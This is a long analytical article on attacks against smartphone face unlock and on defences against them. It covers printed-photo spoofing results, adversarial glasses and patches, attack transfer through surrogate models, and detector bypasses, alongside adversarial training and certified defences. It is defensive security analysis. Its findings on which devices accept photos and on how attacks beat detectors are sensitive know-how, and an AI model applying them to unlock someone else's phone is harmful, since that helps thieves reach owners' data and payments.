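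A later survey, *Face De-Identification* (2026), describes two forms of the attack. In the first, the attacker changes the pattern that the system projects, so a thief would need to control the phone's projector. In the second, the attacker adds light from outside, which someone with a second projector could attempt on a locked phone.

Both forms alter the phase of the projected light, which is each point's position within a repeating pattern of stripes. Face ID projects a random pattern of dots that differs between devices, so the attacker would first have to record that iPhone's pattern and then add dots that the phone would register as its own. The random order of the captures would also make the extra light harder to time. These features look like a sensible defence, but neither survey describes a test of the attack on an iPhone.

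### A reflection of the owner's face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka, who disturbed a camera sensor with radio equipment in another study, have also tried to fool matching and anti-spoofing together with an old stage illusion. In *Ghost Attack* (2026), they placed a sheet of glass at an angle between a camera and a face. The camera saw the face through the glass and, on top of it, a faint reflection of the target's face from a tablet. They write the result as

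captured image = (1 − R) × attacker + R × target

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in their setup. When the two faces are equally bright, the target provides only 9% of the picture. When the target's image is ten times as bright, the two parts are 0.91 × 1 and 0.09 × 10, or nearly equal.

The attacker displays a picture of the target without running a search or needing to know anything about the face model, so this isn't a computed perturbation of the usual kind. In the experiment, photos of 100 people on a laptop screen stood in for the attackers, and an iPhone filmed them. Fitzsimmons and Czajka ran the recordings through five face models and measured how often a video frame matched the intended person.

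| Face model | Matches at a 5% false match rate | Matches at a 1% false match rate |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0% |

At the looser threshold, about 5% of pairs of different people would match without any attack, and most of these results are only slightly above that rate. The paper's highest figure, 32.75% for ArcFace, consists mainly of matches with a third person, which can't let the attacker unlock the target's phone. The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l at the stricter threshold are more impressive, particularly since the averages include frames with a weak reflection. But even a 1% false match rate is 500 times the rate in Android's guide.

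The anti-spoofing results are also weaker than they look. Three detectors accepted between about 80% and 96% of the frames with a strong reflection as live faces, but they had already accepted between about 90% and 95% of the pictures without it. A good detector should have rejected those pictures, since they showed a laptop screen and not a living person. The reflection made two of the three detectors more likely to reject the images.

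Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that testing living subjects wouldn't have changed their main conclusions, but they didn't use hardware that measures depth with projected light. On an iPhone, most of the infrared dots would pass through the glass and fall on the thief's face, so the depth map should show the thief's shape. If faces on LCD screens don't show up in Face ID's infrared images, as they don't in Windows Hello's, the reflection would hardly appear in them either.

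### What it takes to beat several checks at once

An attack's chance of opening a phone depends on how often the same attempt passes both matching and anti-spoofing, but Fitzsimmons and Czajka report the two rates only separately. Yang and colleagues report both steps for one device, S-1. It matched 33 of the 50 patch wearers to their victims, and its anti-spoofing check then rejected 10 of those 33, or about 30%. The online services had rejected 8.5% of wearers on average. The groups aren't quite the same, but the difference suggests that anti-spoofing on a device with extra sensors can be considerably harder to pass than a check that receives only a picture.

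To attack Face ID in the same way, a thief would need a single object that resembled the owner in both depth and infrared. To design it, the thief would also need surrogate models that use depth and infrared images, and Apple trained its networks partly on such images from its own studies. A patch computed on models for colour pictures might still transfer to Face ID, because it has some of the owner's real features, but the tests on colour services can't establish that.

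The thief also has to estimate the shape and infrared appearance of the owner's face. The shaped patches and the fake infrared video that fooled Windows Hello suggest that photos may be enough for a rough estimate of both. But an error in the depth of a nose is harder to notice in a photo than an error in its colour, and Apple's guides don't state how large an error Face ID tolerates.

A solid patch has an advantage over projected light because it appears in every depth map and infrared image, whatever order the phone takes them in. Choosing the patch's size is harder, because a larger patch hides more of the thief's features but gives the anti-spoofing network more artificial material to detect. The eyes also have to look open and attentive, although in 2019 tape on a pair of glasses was enough to imitate that.

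### Whether anyone has opened an iPhone this way

None of the attacks on depth, infrared or colour recognition described here has opened a current iPhone through Face ID. RealAI came closest to testing this, but the glasses that reportedly opened 19 Android phones failed on an iPhone 11. The other researchers used public face models, online services, devices they didn't name, or an iPhone's camera but not Face ID.

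How much this absence tells us depends on how likely a successful attack would be to appear in print. Suppose that someone initially gives a 50% chance to the idea that a workable attack exists. If researchers would have found and published such an attack with a probability of 90%, hearing nothing should reduce that chance to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

or 9%. If they would have done so with a probability of only 20%, because few have tried, the chance falls only to 44%.

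Face ID is a famous target, and a team that defeated it with a printed pattern would attract a lot of attention, so there is reason to expect a report of a successful attack. But a serious attempt needs 3D printing, infrared measurements and many volunteers, and a failed attempt may go unpublished. A criminal or a government with a working method would have good reason to keep it secret. Researchers may also withhold a manufacturer's name, as Yang and colleagues did.

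That no one has published a success is therefore moderate evidence that an ordinary thief can't easily do this, since a cheap and reliable method would probably have spread, but it is only weak evidence against an expensive attack on one particular owner. A direct test would be much more informative. It would compare shaped patches with plain copies of the victims' features that no search had altered, using many attacker-victim pairs and iPhones on which the victims had enrolled in person.

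## Whether the attacker needs a perturbation at all

An attacker who computes a pattern to impersonate a phone's owner normally starts with a photo of the owner, because the computation needs a target face. Holding that photo up to the phone takes much less effort and no knowledge of neural networks. Gilmer and colleagues argued that attackers will use an easy method if one works, and the consumer group Which? has tested how often holding up a photo works.

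### How often a printed photo is enough

Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and a printed photo of the owner fooled 133 of them, or 64%, according to Speight. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. It therefore rose by 19 percentage points and then fell by 9, which Speight reports relative to the previous year's share, as a jump of 35% and an improvement of 13%. Which? tests about 60 phones a year, so a fall of 9 points is five or six phones, and a slightly different choice of models could have produced it.

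The percentages also give every phone model equal weight, however few people own it, so they don't mean that a thief with a photo could open 64% of stolen phones. Still, the weakness is common. Which? found it in phones from 13 brands, including recent flagships such as the Oppo Find X9 Pro and the OnePlus 15.

Samsung's Galaxy S26 range passed the latest tests, although the S25 range had failed. Speight describes Face ID, the depth-sensing systems on some of Honor's "Pro" phones and the ordinary cameras on recent Pixels as much harder to fool. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that flat images did not fool some newer Pixels in the tests. A phone that passes has resisted a printed photo, but a video or a mask might still open it. Honor told Which? that photos, videos and masks can all trick systems with an ordinary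 camera.

Owners may not know that their phone has this weakness. Motorola and OnePlus together released 27 of the vulnerable models without a warning that Which? considers adequate. OnePlus disagrees, saying that before users turn the feature on, they must read a warning that a similar-looking person or object could in rare cases fool the camera.

### What it took to fool five phones

*Facial Recognition Research* (Gonzalez and Moles, 2022) describes tests by the security company IOActive on five Android 10 phones that each recognised faces with a single front camera. The phones were a Samsung Galaxy S10+, a OnePlus 7 Pro, a Vivo V15 Pro, a Xiaomi Mi 9 and a Nokia 9 PureView. The researchers fooled every phone for at least one of five volunteers. IOActive sells security testing, so it benefits when manufacturers worry about their products, but Which? found broadly similar results.

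The researchers had better photos than most thieves would. They photographed each volunteer from the front, in the same light and at about the same distance as when the volunteer enrolled, then retouched the pictures to make the skin look more natural and the face less flat. A holiday photo from social media would be much less suitable.

Gonzalez and Moles calculated the spoof acceptance rate, the share of fakes a phone accepts, as

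spoof acceptance rate = successful attempts / (attempts per face × enrolled faces) × 100%

They normally made 20 attempts per face, so if a photo opened the phone in 6 of them, the rate would be 30%.

As with printed glasses, an average can hide large differences between people. A rate of 20% over five people could mean that each person's photo works one time in five, or that one person's photo always works and the other four never do. Gonzalez and Moles saw weak signs that their results depended on the volunteers' ethnicity, possibly because of how the cameras captured contrast in different skin tones, but they say five people are too few to establish this.

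They also examined the software on the OnePlus phone. It first checked that the picture showed a whole, front-facing face with open eyes, then calculated a liveness score, and then got a match score from the protected hardware. During this process it logged detailed messages, which the researchers planned to use to make their photos more effective. A similar log on a practice phone could give an attacker some of the feedback that a lock screen doesn't show.

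### What Android's classes allow

The Android Open Source Project sorts biometrics into three classes, partly by their spoof acceptance rate. The class limits what a recognised face can authorise.

| Class | Highest spoof acceptance rate | What a match can authorise | Example of face unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 30% | Unlocking the phone | Fairphone |
| Class 2 | 20% | Unlocking the phone and some checks inside apps | Samsung Galaxy |
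| Class 3 | 7% | Also payments and passkeys | Pixel 8 and later |

A passkey is a cryptographic key that replaces a password. According to Biometric Update's *Apple adds limited facial unlock to foldable iPhone without Face ID*, Android requires a Class 3 biometric to use a passkey, and face unlock on every Galaxy phone reaches only Class 2. Samsung Wallet also doesn't accept face unlock for payments.

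A phone can meet the limit for its class and still unlock when shown a photo. If a photo succeeded in 20% of attempts, the highest rate allowed in Class 2, three independent attempts would unlock the phone about half the time. A phone's class also doesn't reliably predict whether a photo will work, since the Galaxy S25 and S26 are both in Class 2 but only the S25 failed the Which? test.

Pixel phones can reach Class 3 without a depth sensor because the class depends on how many fakes a phone accepts and how well it protects the data, and doesn't require a particular camera. A neural network can learn from examples to recognise signs of a fake in an ordinary picture, such as the texture of paper, the glare of a screen or shadows that don't fit the light in the room. Google's explanation, advances in machine learning, fits this approach but doesn't specify which signs a Pixel looks for.

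An anti-spoofing check that learns from pictures may also be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. An attacker could in principle compute a change that makes the check classify a photo of the owner as a live face while barely altering the owner's features. The attacker would then have to fool only the anti-spoofing check, because the face model would correctly recognize the owner.

### Apple's face unlock without a depth sensor

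Apple's foldable iPhone Duo doesn't have Face ID and normally relies on a fingerprint reader, Touch ID. On 16 November 2026, Apple released a test version of its software that included Unlock with Front Camera, a feature that recognises the owner through the ordinary camera on the outer screen. The feature was still in testing in early December. AppleInsider expected the final release later that month (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026).

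Engadget's *The iPhone Duo gets face unlock with the latest iOS 27 beta* reports that Apple's face unlock opens only the lock screen, and the owner still needs Touch ID to unlock individual apps, see passwords or use Apple Pay. It also switches off after 45 minutes without use, compared with four hours on Motorola's phones. A thief with no picture of the Duo's owner would have to find one and make a convincing fake before the 45 minutes ran out.

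The setup warning for the iPhone Duo's face unlock says the feature "isn't as secure as Touch ID or Face ID". Apple expanded on this in the third beta. T3's *Apple adding face unlock to iPhone Duo at last* quotes Apple as saying that someone who looks like the owner may be able to unlock the phone, and that without depth data the feature is less able to detect "sophisticated spoofing attacks". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *苹果首款折叠 iPhone Duo 新特性，iOS 27.3 将支持外屏前摄解锁* that Apple recommends Touch ID or a passcode when security matters more.

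The evidence on photos is thin and contradictory. When Engadget held a photo of the user up to the camera, the phone stayed locked. Three days after the first test version came out, 快科技's *博主实测翻车* (2026), a short report from another Chinese site, described a blogger's video in which a photo unlocked a Duo. The report doesn't name the blogger or describe the method. AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) says a photo can't trick the feature, while T3 says one will. T3 doesn't report a test and bases its claim on the phone's lack of a depth sensor, but recent Pixels show that a phone can reject photos without one.

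Engadget and the blogger could both be right. If the Duo accepted a photo in 20% of attempts, a single attempt would usually fail, so Engadget's result is mainly evidence against the phone accepting nearly any photo. The video, if genuine, shows that a photo can work but not how often. A test with several owners and a fixed number of attempts, like IOActive's, would be much better evidence than either, particularly if it used the finished software.

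### Where a photo ends and a perturbation begins

When a photo of the owner unlocks a phone, the face model has correctly recognised the owner, but the phone has mistaken a picture for a live person. The printed glasses of 2016 instead caused the face model to misidentify a live person. Many other attacks combine a likeness of the owner with changes meant to fool a model.

Gonzalez and Moles's retouched photos are an early step in that direction. The researchers adjusted contrast and backgrounds by eye to make a flat picture look deeper to the phone. An attacker might compute a perturbation for the same purpose. If a program had used the phone's liveness score to choose similar changes, the result would count as an adversarial perturbation, even if it looked the same as the hand-retouched picture.

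RealAI's glasses are based on the owner's eye region, and the AT3D patch starts from the owner's estimated face shape, so both contain much more of the owner's appearance. Either could succeed because it looks like part of the owner's face, because the search found a weakness in the face model, or for both reasons.

A good likeness of the owner should fool many unfamiliar models, because any accurate face model has to respond to the owner's real features. AT3D succeeded about twice as often on a commercial service when its search began with the victim's features, which suggests that likeness accounted for much of the success. But the search ran in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how well likeness works alone.

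### The control that would show what the search adds

To measure what the search adds, researchers could print the same area of the owner's face without using the search, and test both versions on the same wearers and phones. For glasses, the comparison would be an unaltered picture of the owner's eyes on the same frames. For AT3D, it would be the patch as it was before the first step of the search. The wearers would also need to try plain glasses or a blank patch, and then nothing at all, to check whether covering part of the face or naturally resembling the owner is enough to unlock the phone.

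Suppose that 50 people each tried to open somebody else's phone, with these invented results:

| What the attacker wore | Phones opened |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 50 |
| Plain glasses | 1 of 50 |
| Glasses with an unaltered print of the owner's eyes | 20 of 50 |
| Glasses with a computed pattern based on the owner's eyes | 30 of 50 |

The unaltered print opened 20 phones and the computed pattern opened 30, so the search added only 10.

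The control needs a fairly large test. Yang and colleagues tried their patches on only ten pairs of people per phone. If a computed patch worked for seven pairs and an unaltered one for four, the difference could easily be due to chance. Two patches that each had a 55% chance of success per pair would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, if the results were independent.

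Yang and colleagues don't report a test of the unaltered patch, and neither published account of RealAI's demonstration mentions an equivalent print. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues checked that their networks recognised the wearers correctly without the glasses. This rules out a natural resemblance to the target but doesn't show how well a frame-shaped piece of the target's face would have worked.

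The GaP researchers compared a computed forehead patch with a piece of another person's forehead, though only for dodging. The computed patch's advantage was 75 percentage points on ArcFace, the model used to compute the patch, but only 18 on FaceNet. A large gain on a thief's own model might likewise mostly disappear on a phone.

RealAI's glasses may have opened few or no phones that a plain photo would not have opened. At the average rate Which? found, a photo would have opened roughly 12 of RealAI's 19 Android phones. The real number may have been higher, because the five phones IOActive tested were closer in age to RealAI's, included three from Chinese brands, and all accepted a photo of at least one person.

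### Phones on which a perturbation could matter

If a phone unlocks for a photo of its owner, an adversarial perturbation gives a thief almost no advantage. It takes more work, usually requires the same photo, and still has to get past the same lock screen. Since the phone allows only a few attempts, the thief would do better to try the photo first.

Phones with depth and infrared sensors reject photos, and their sensors also make flat adversarial patterns much less useful. A thief would have to choose between computing a three-dimensional adversarial object and copying the owner's face as closely as possible.

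An attacker has the most use for a printed pattern on phones that reject photos but rely on an ordinary camera, such as recent Pixels, the Galaxy S26 and perhaps the iPhone Duo. Their cameras don't measure depth, so a pattern on glasses doesn't have to reproduce the shape of the owner's face. The wearer's live face may also help the attacker pass an anti-spoofing check that looks for paper and screens. The Which? tests used printed photos, so a pass doesn't show that a phone would reject patterned glasses.

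The size of this group is unclear. Of the 208 phones Which? tested, 75 resisted a photo, but Speight doesn't say how many of those have depth sensors. Within the group, an attacker would gain the most from fooling a Pixel, where a successful impersonation could also authorise a payment.

Even on these phones, a pattern has to work better than the other fakes a thief could make, including videos and masks. A Class 3 phone may accept at most 7% of the fakes in Google's test. A fake that succeeded at that rate would have a 30% chance of opening the phone within five attempts, if the attempts were independent. A computed pattern that worked in 20% of attempts would raise the chance to 67%, which would make it worth the effort for a thief. Google's test doesn't include computed patterns, so the 7% limit doesn't rule out one that works this often.

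## Whether the face model itself can be hardened

A phone that rejects photos but has only an ordinary camera relies heavily on its face model to stop a thief in patterned glasses. The phone's maker could try to train the model to resist such patterns. Researchers have tested this mostly on public networks, including VGG-Face.

### Training against the attacker's best change

The usual method is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it to give the right name anyway. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, describe the goal as finding the network settings θ that make

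average over training pictures of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

as small as possible. Here f is the network, x is a picture, y is the right name, and δ is a change no larger than the limit ε. The part in brackets is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that does the most harm. Training adjusts the settings to reduce that harm, and then the attack starts again on the adjusted network.

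Suppose one version of a network has a loss of 0.1 on an unaltered picture and 3.0 on the worst permitted alteration, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training would produce the first version because it minimizes the loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training, which minimizes the loss on the worst alteration, would produce the second. This hardened network is slightly worse on ordinary pictures, so a phone using it could reject its owner more often.

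Adversarial training works fairly well against the kinds of changes used in training. Wu and colleagues adapted VGG-Face to recognise ten celebrities, and it was right 98.94% of the time on unaltered pictures. Faint changes of up to 8 levels per colour value reduced its accuracy to 0%. After adversarial training, in which the limit on changes rose in stages to 16 levels, the network was right 73.62% of the time under the same attack, even though the attacker knew its new settings. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 90.64%.

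### Why this doesn't stop patterned glasses

Adversarial training exposes the network only to changes within a set limit. If the limit is 8 levels, a colour value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, anywhere in the picture. Patterned glasses change only part of the picture, but they can turn a 100 into 0 or 255, so the network never trains on anything like them.

In the earlier linear calculation with equal weights, changing all 150,528 input values by 8 levels shifts the sum about as much as changing the 9,800 values in the frames by 123 levels, roughly the distance from mid-grey to black. The glasses therefore aren't simply a stronger attack. If training made the network less sensitive to every input, it should help against both attacks.

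This hardening helped little in practice against glasses. Wu and colleagues added eyeglass frames to stored pictures, computed to make the hardened networks misidentify the wearer. The best network recognised fewer than 40% of the pictures under a strong attack, and fewer than 70% even without an attack. They also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, but its accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

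### Training with rectangles

Wu and colleagues then trained the network on pictures with a rectangle covering about 10% of the image. A program slides a grey rectangle across the face, five pixels at a time, and keeps the position that raises the network's error most. It then fills the rectangle with the colours it computes will raise the error most. A network that learns to recognise faces when any one part is unreliable may also recognise people wearing patterned frames, although the frames have a different shape.

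The table shows how often each network still gave the right name when tested with patches designed to make it give a chosen wrong one.

| Training | No patch | Patch on 10% of the image | Patch on 20% | Patch on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faint changes, up to 16 levels | 94.2% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
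| Rectangles | 99.3% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

In this test, training with rectangles was very effective against patches covering up to 15% of the image and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Most of the protection disappeared when the patch covered a quarter of the image. Wu and colleagues concentrated on small patterns because large ones look suspicious, but that hardly matters to a thief trying to unlock a device in private.

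The rectangles also gave no useful protection against faint changes to the whole image. At 8 levels, accuracy was still 0%. A maker worried about both attacks would have to train against both. *StyleAT* (2026) takes this approach with faint changes and larger changes to a face's appearance. It uses weakened attacks because computing the strongest ones every time could make training impractical.

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tests hardened versions of ArcFace and CosFace against a method that generates a whole adversarial face. An attacker who can choose the kind of change has a good reason to pick one the model wasn't trained to resist.

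### The same defence on other networks

In *FaceSec*, Tong, Chen and colleagues tested how far such results apply to other attacks and networks. They varied the kind of perturbation, the attacker's knowledge and aim (dodging or impersonation), and whether a pattern had to work on one picture or many. Two of the researchers had also helped develop the rectangle defence.

Glasses with a computed pattern fooled a VGG-Face network that recognises 100 people in 99% of pictures. After the network was retrained with rectangles, it was right more than 70% of the time against the glasses. But a face mask printed with a coarse grid of coloured squares still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained networks. On the fifth, FaceNet, the mask's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective. A maker therefore can't assume that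 a defence tested on VGG-Face with glasses will protect a different network, or even protect the same network from a different accessory.

These were digital dodging attacks, but they are also relevant to impersonation, because when a model chooses from a fixed list of names, anyone who passes as someone else has also avoided being recognised as themselves. If even the best dodging attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, impersonation can't succeed more often. This limit doesn't apply directly to a phone, which has never learned to recognise the thief.

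The attacker's knowledge also made a large difference. The table shows how often computed glasses caused a wrong answer on three networks without the rectangle defence.

| What the attacker knew | VGG-Face | FaceNet | Largest ArcFace network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the design nor the training pictures | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| The training pictures | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| The network's design | 70% | 90% | 26% |
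| Both | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The design is the arrangement of the network's layers, without its trained settings. Keeping it secret helped far more than keeping the training pictures secret. A maker's secrecy may therefore protect a phone considerably, but someone who worked out the design from a practice phone could undo much of that protection. Attackers can also improve their surrogate models. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes a method that trains them from different starting settings and saves several intermediate versions, so that the attack transfers better to other face models.

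Systems that compare embeddings, as phones do, were easier to dodge without inside knowledge. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, glasses succeeded 79% of the time on VGG-Face and 54% on FaceNet, compared with 23% and 13% when the networks matched faces to a list of people. The two tests used different sets of pictures, which may account for some of the difference.

Glasses designed to work on many people were less effective. On the smallest ArcFace network, the success rate fell from 100% for glasses computed for one picture to 8% for a design shared by 20 pictures. A shared face mask still succeeded 67% of the time. This drop matters less to a thief, who needs a pattern for only one face, than to someone who wants to sell ready-made disguises.

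### Detecting the pattern

A maker can also leave the face model unchanged and add a detector that looks for adversarial patterns. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe SentiNet, which finds the part of a picture that most affects the network's output and pastes it onto other pictures. If the network misclassifies those too, SentiNet flags the part as malicious. A pattern computed for one thief's face might escape this test because it may not work on other faces.

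Other defences try to clean the picture. *FaceGuard* (2020) trains three networks together. One keeps producing new adversarial faces, one learns to detect them, and one learns to remove the changes. However, cleaning doesn't reliably remove every alteration. *Flux-Guard* (2026), which alters photos to protect people's privacy, kept a high success rate after two kinds of blurring, JPEG compression and a cleaning method based on an image generator. These were changes to digital pictures, not patterns worn in front of a camera.

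Sharif and colleagues tested two defences against glasses designed by their generator network, which imitates real frames. They first added ordinary-looking generated glasses to the training pictures. Such glasses, though not computed to fool the larger VGG-Face network, had made it misidentify people 26.87% of the time. Retraining cut this to at most 4.60%, and the network was still right 98% of the time on unaltered pictures. But glasses computed to fool the retrained networks still succeeded in 88% to 100% of digital impersonation attempts. This defence was much weaker than training with rectangles because the training glasses weren't adversarial.

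They then trained a detector on pictures of 170 people and an altered copy of each picture. On 20 other people, it caught every altered picture and raised no false alarms. But the attackers in that test had not tried to evade the detector, so the result doesn't show that it is a perfect defence.

When Sharif and colleagues changed the attack to target the detector as well, impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the smaller VGG-Face network and 90% on the larger one, compared with 100% and 88% without the detector. The new glasses were more conspicuous, and the attackers knew the settings of both networks. A detector with secret settings would be harder to fool.

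Results like this are common. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods and found that some failed even when the attacker didn't know about the defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks designed with full knowledge of a defence could substantially bypass existing patch defences, although PAD remained robust. It also found that a smoother patch easily bypasses a defence that looks for abrupt changes between pixels. The paper didn't test faces, but this finding probably applies to them, since the printed glasses of 2016 already had fairly smooth patterns.

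### Guarantees against small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, so adapting to the defence doesn't help an attacker who stays within those limits. Many certified defences against patches cover one part of the picture at a time and compare the model's outputs. If the cover is larger than the patch, at least one of the covered copies hides the patch completely.

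A phone could use this idea by unlocking only if every covered copy matched the owner. In the copy that hid the thief's patch, the phone would see only the thief's own features and would normally refuse to unlock. The owner, though, would also have to match with each part of their face covered. Suppose that the phone makes ten copies and the owner passes on each one 98% of the time. If the results were independent, the owner would pass on all ten only

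0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82% of the time. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the copies come from the same picture, but the owner would still have to enter the passcode more often.

Glasses are also hard for this defence to handle because they stretch across the face. A cover large enough to hide them would hide both eyes, which face models rely on heavily. The proof gives no guarantee if a thief wears a pattern larger than the cover.

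Earlier methods also can't certify a picture that the network gets wrong, or one whose covered copies receive different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some of these pictures, but its method is for image classification in general, not face unlock. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have made little use of certified defences for faces, possibly because face models are complex and face images contain so many values.

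### Hardening, extra sensors or fewer permissions

Hardening is most attractive for phones that already have a good anti-spoofing check but no depth sensor. A maker can deliver a new face model in a software update. Results from training with rectangles suggest that hardening could reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. But even a perfectly hardened face model would match a photo of the owner, so hardening does little for the many phones that a photo can unlock.

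Depth and infrared sensors can stop both photos and flat patterns, so they protect against a wider range of attackers. They add to a phone's price, and a maker can't install them in phones it has already sold. Shaped patches have also fooled some phones with depth cameras. A maker that can afford the sensors should probably add them first and also harden the models that use their images.

Restricting what a face can authorise works however the thief fooled the phone, even if the method is unpublished. A phone can require a fingerprint or passcode for payments and saved passwords, as the iPhone Duo does. The owner loses some convenience, and a thief who gets past the lock screen can still read messages and email. For a cheap phone, this is the most dependable of the three measures. Pixels allow payments by face with an ordinary camera, so hardening the face model would help them more.

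Certification could help buyers judge a maker's claims. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is an international standard for testing resistance to fakes, and the FIDO Alliance runs a certification programme for biometrics. But a certificate is good evidence of hardening only if the laboratory computed attacks against the product's own face model and adapted them to its defences. A hardened model and an unhardened one could get the same result in a test that used only photos, videos and ordinary masks.
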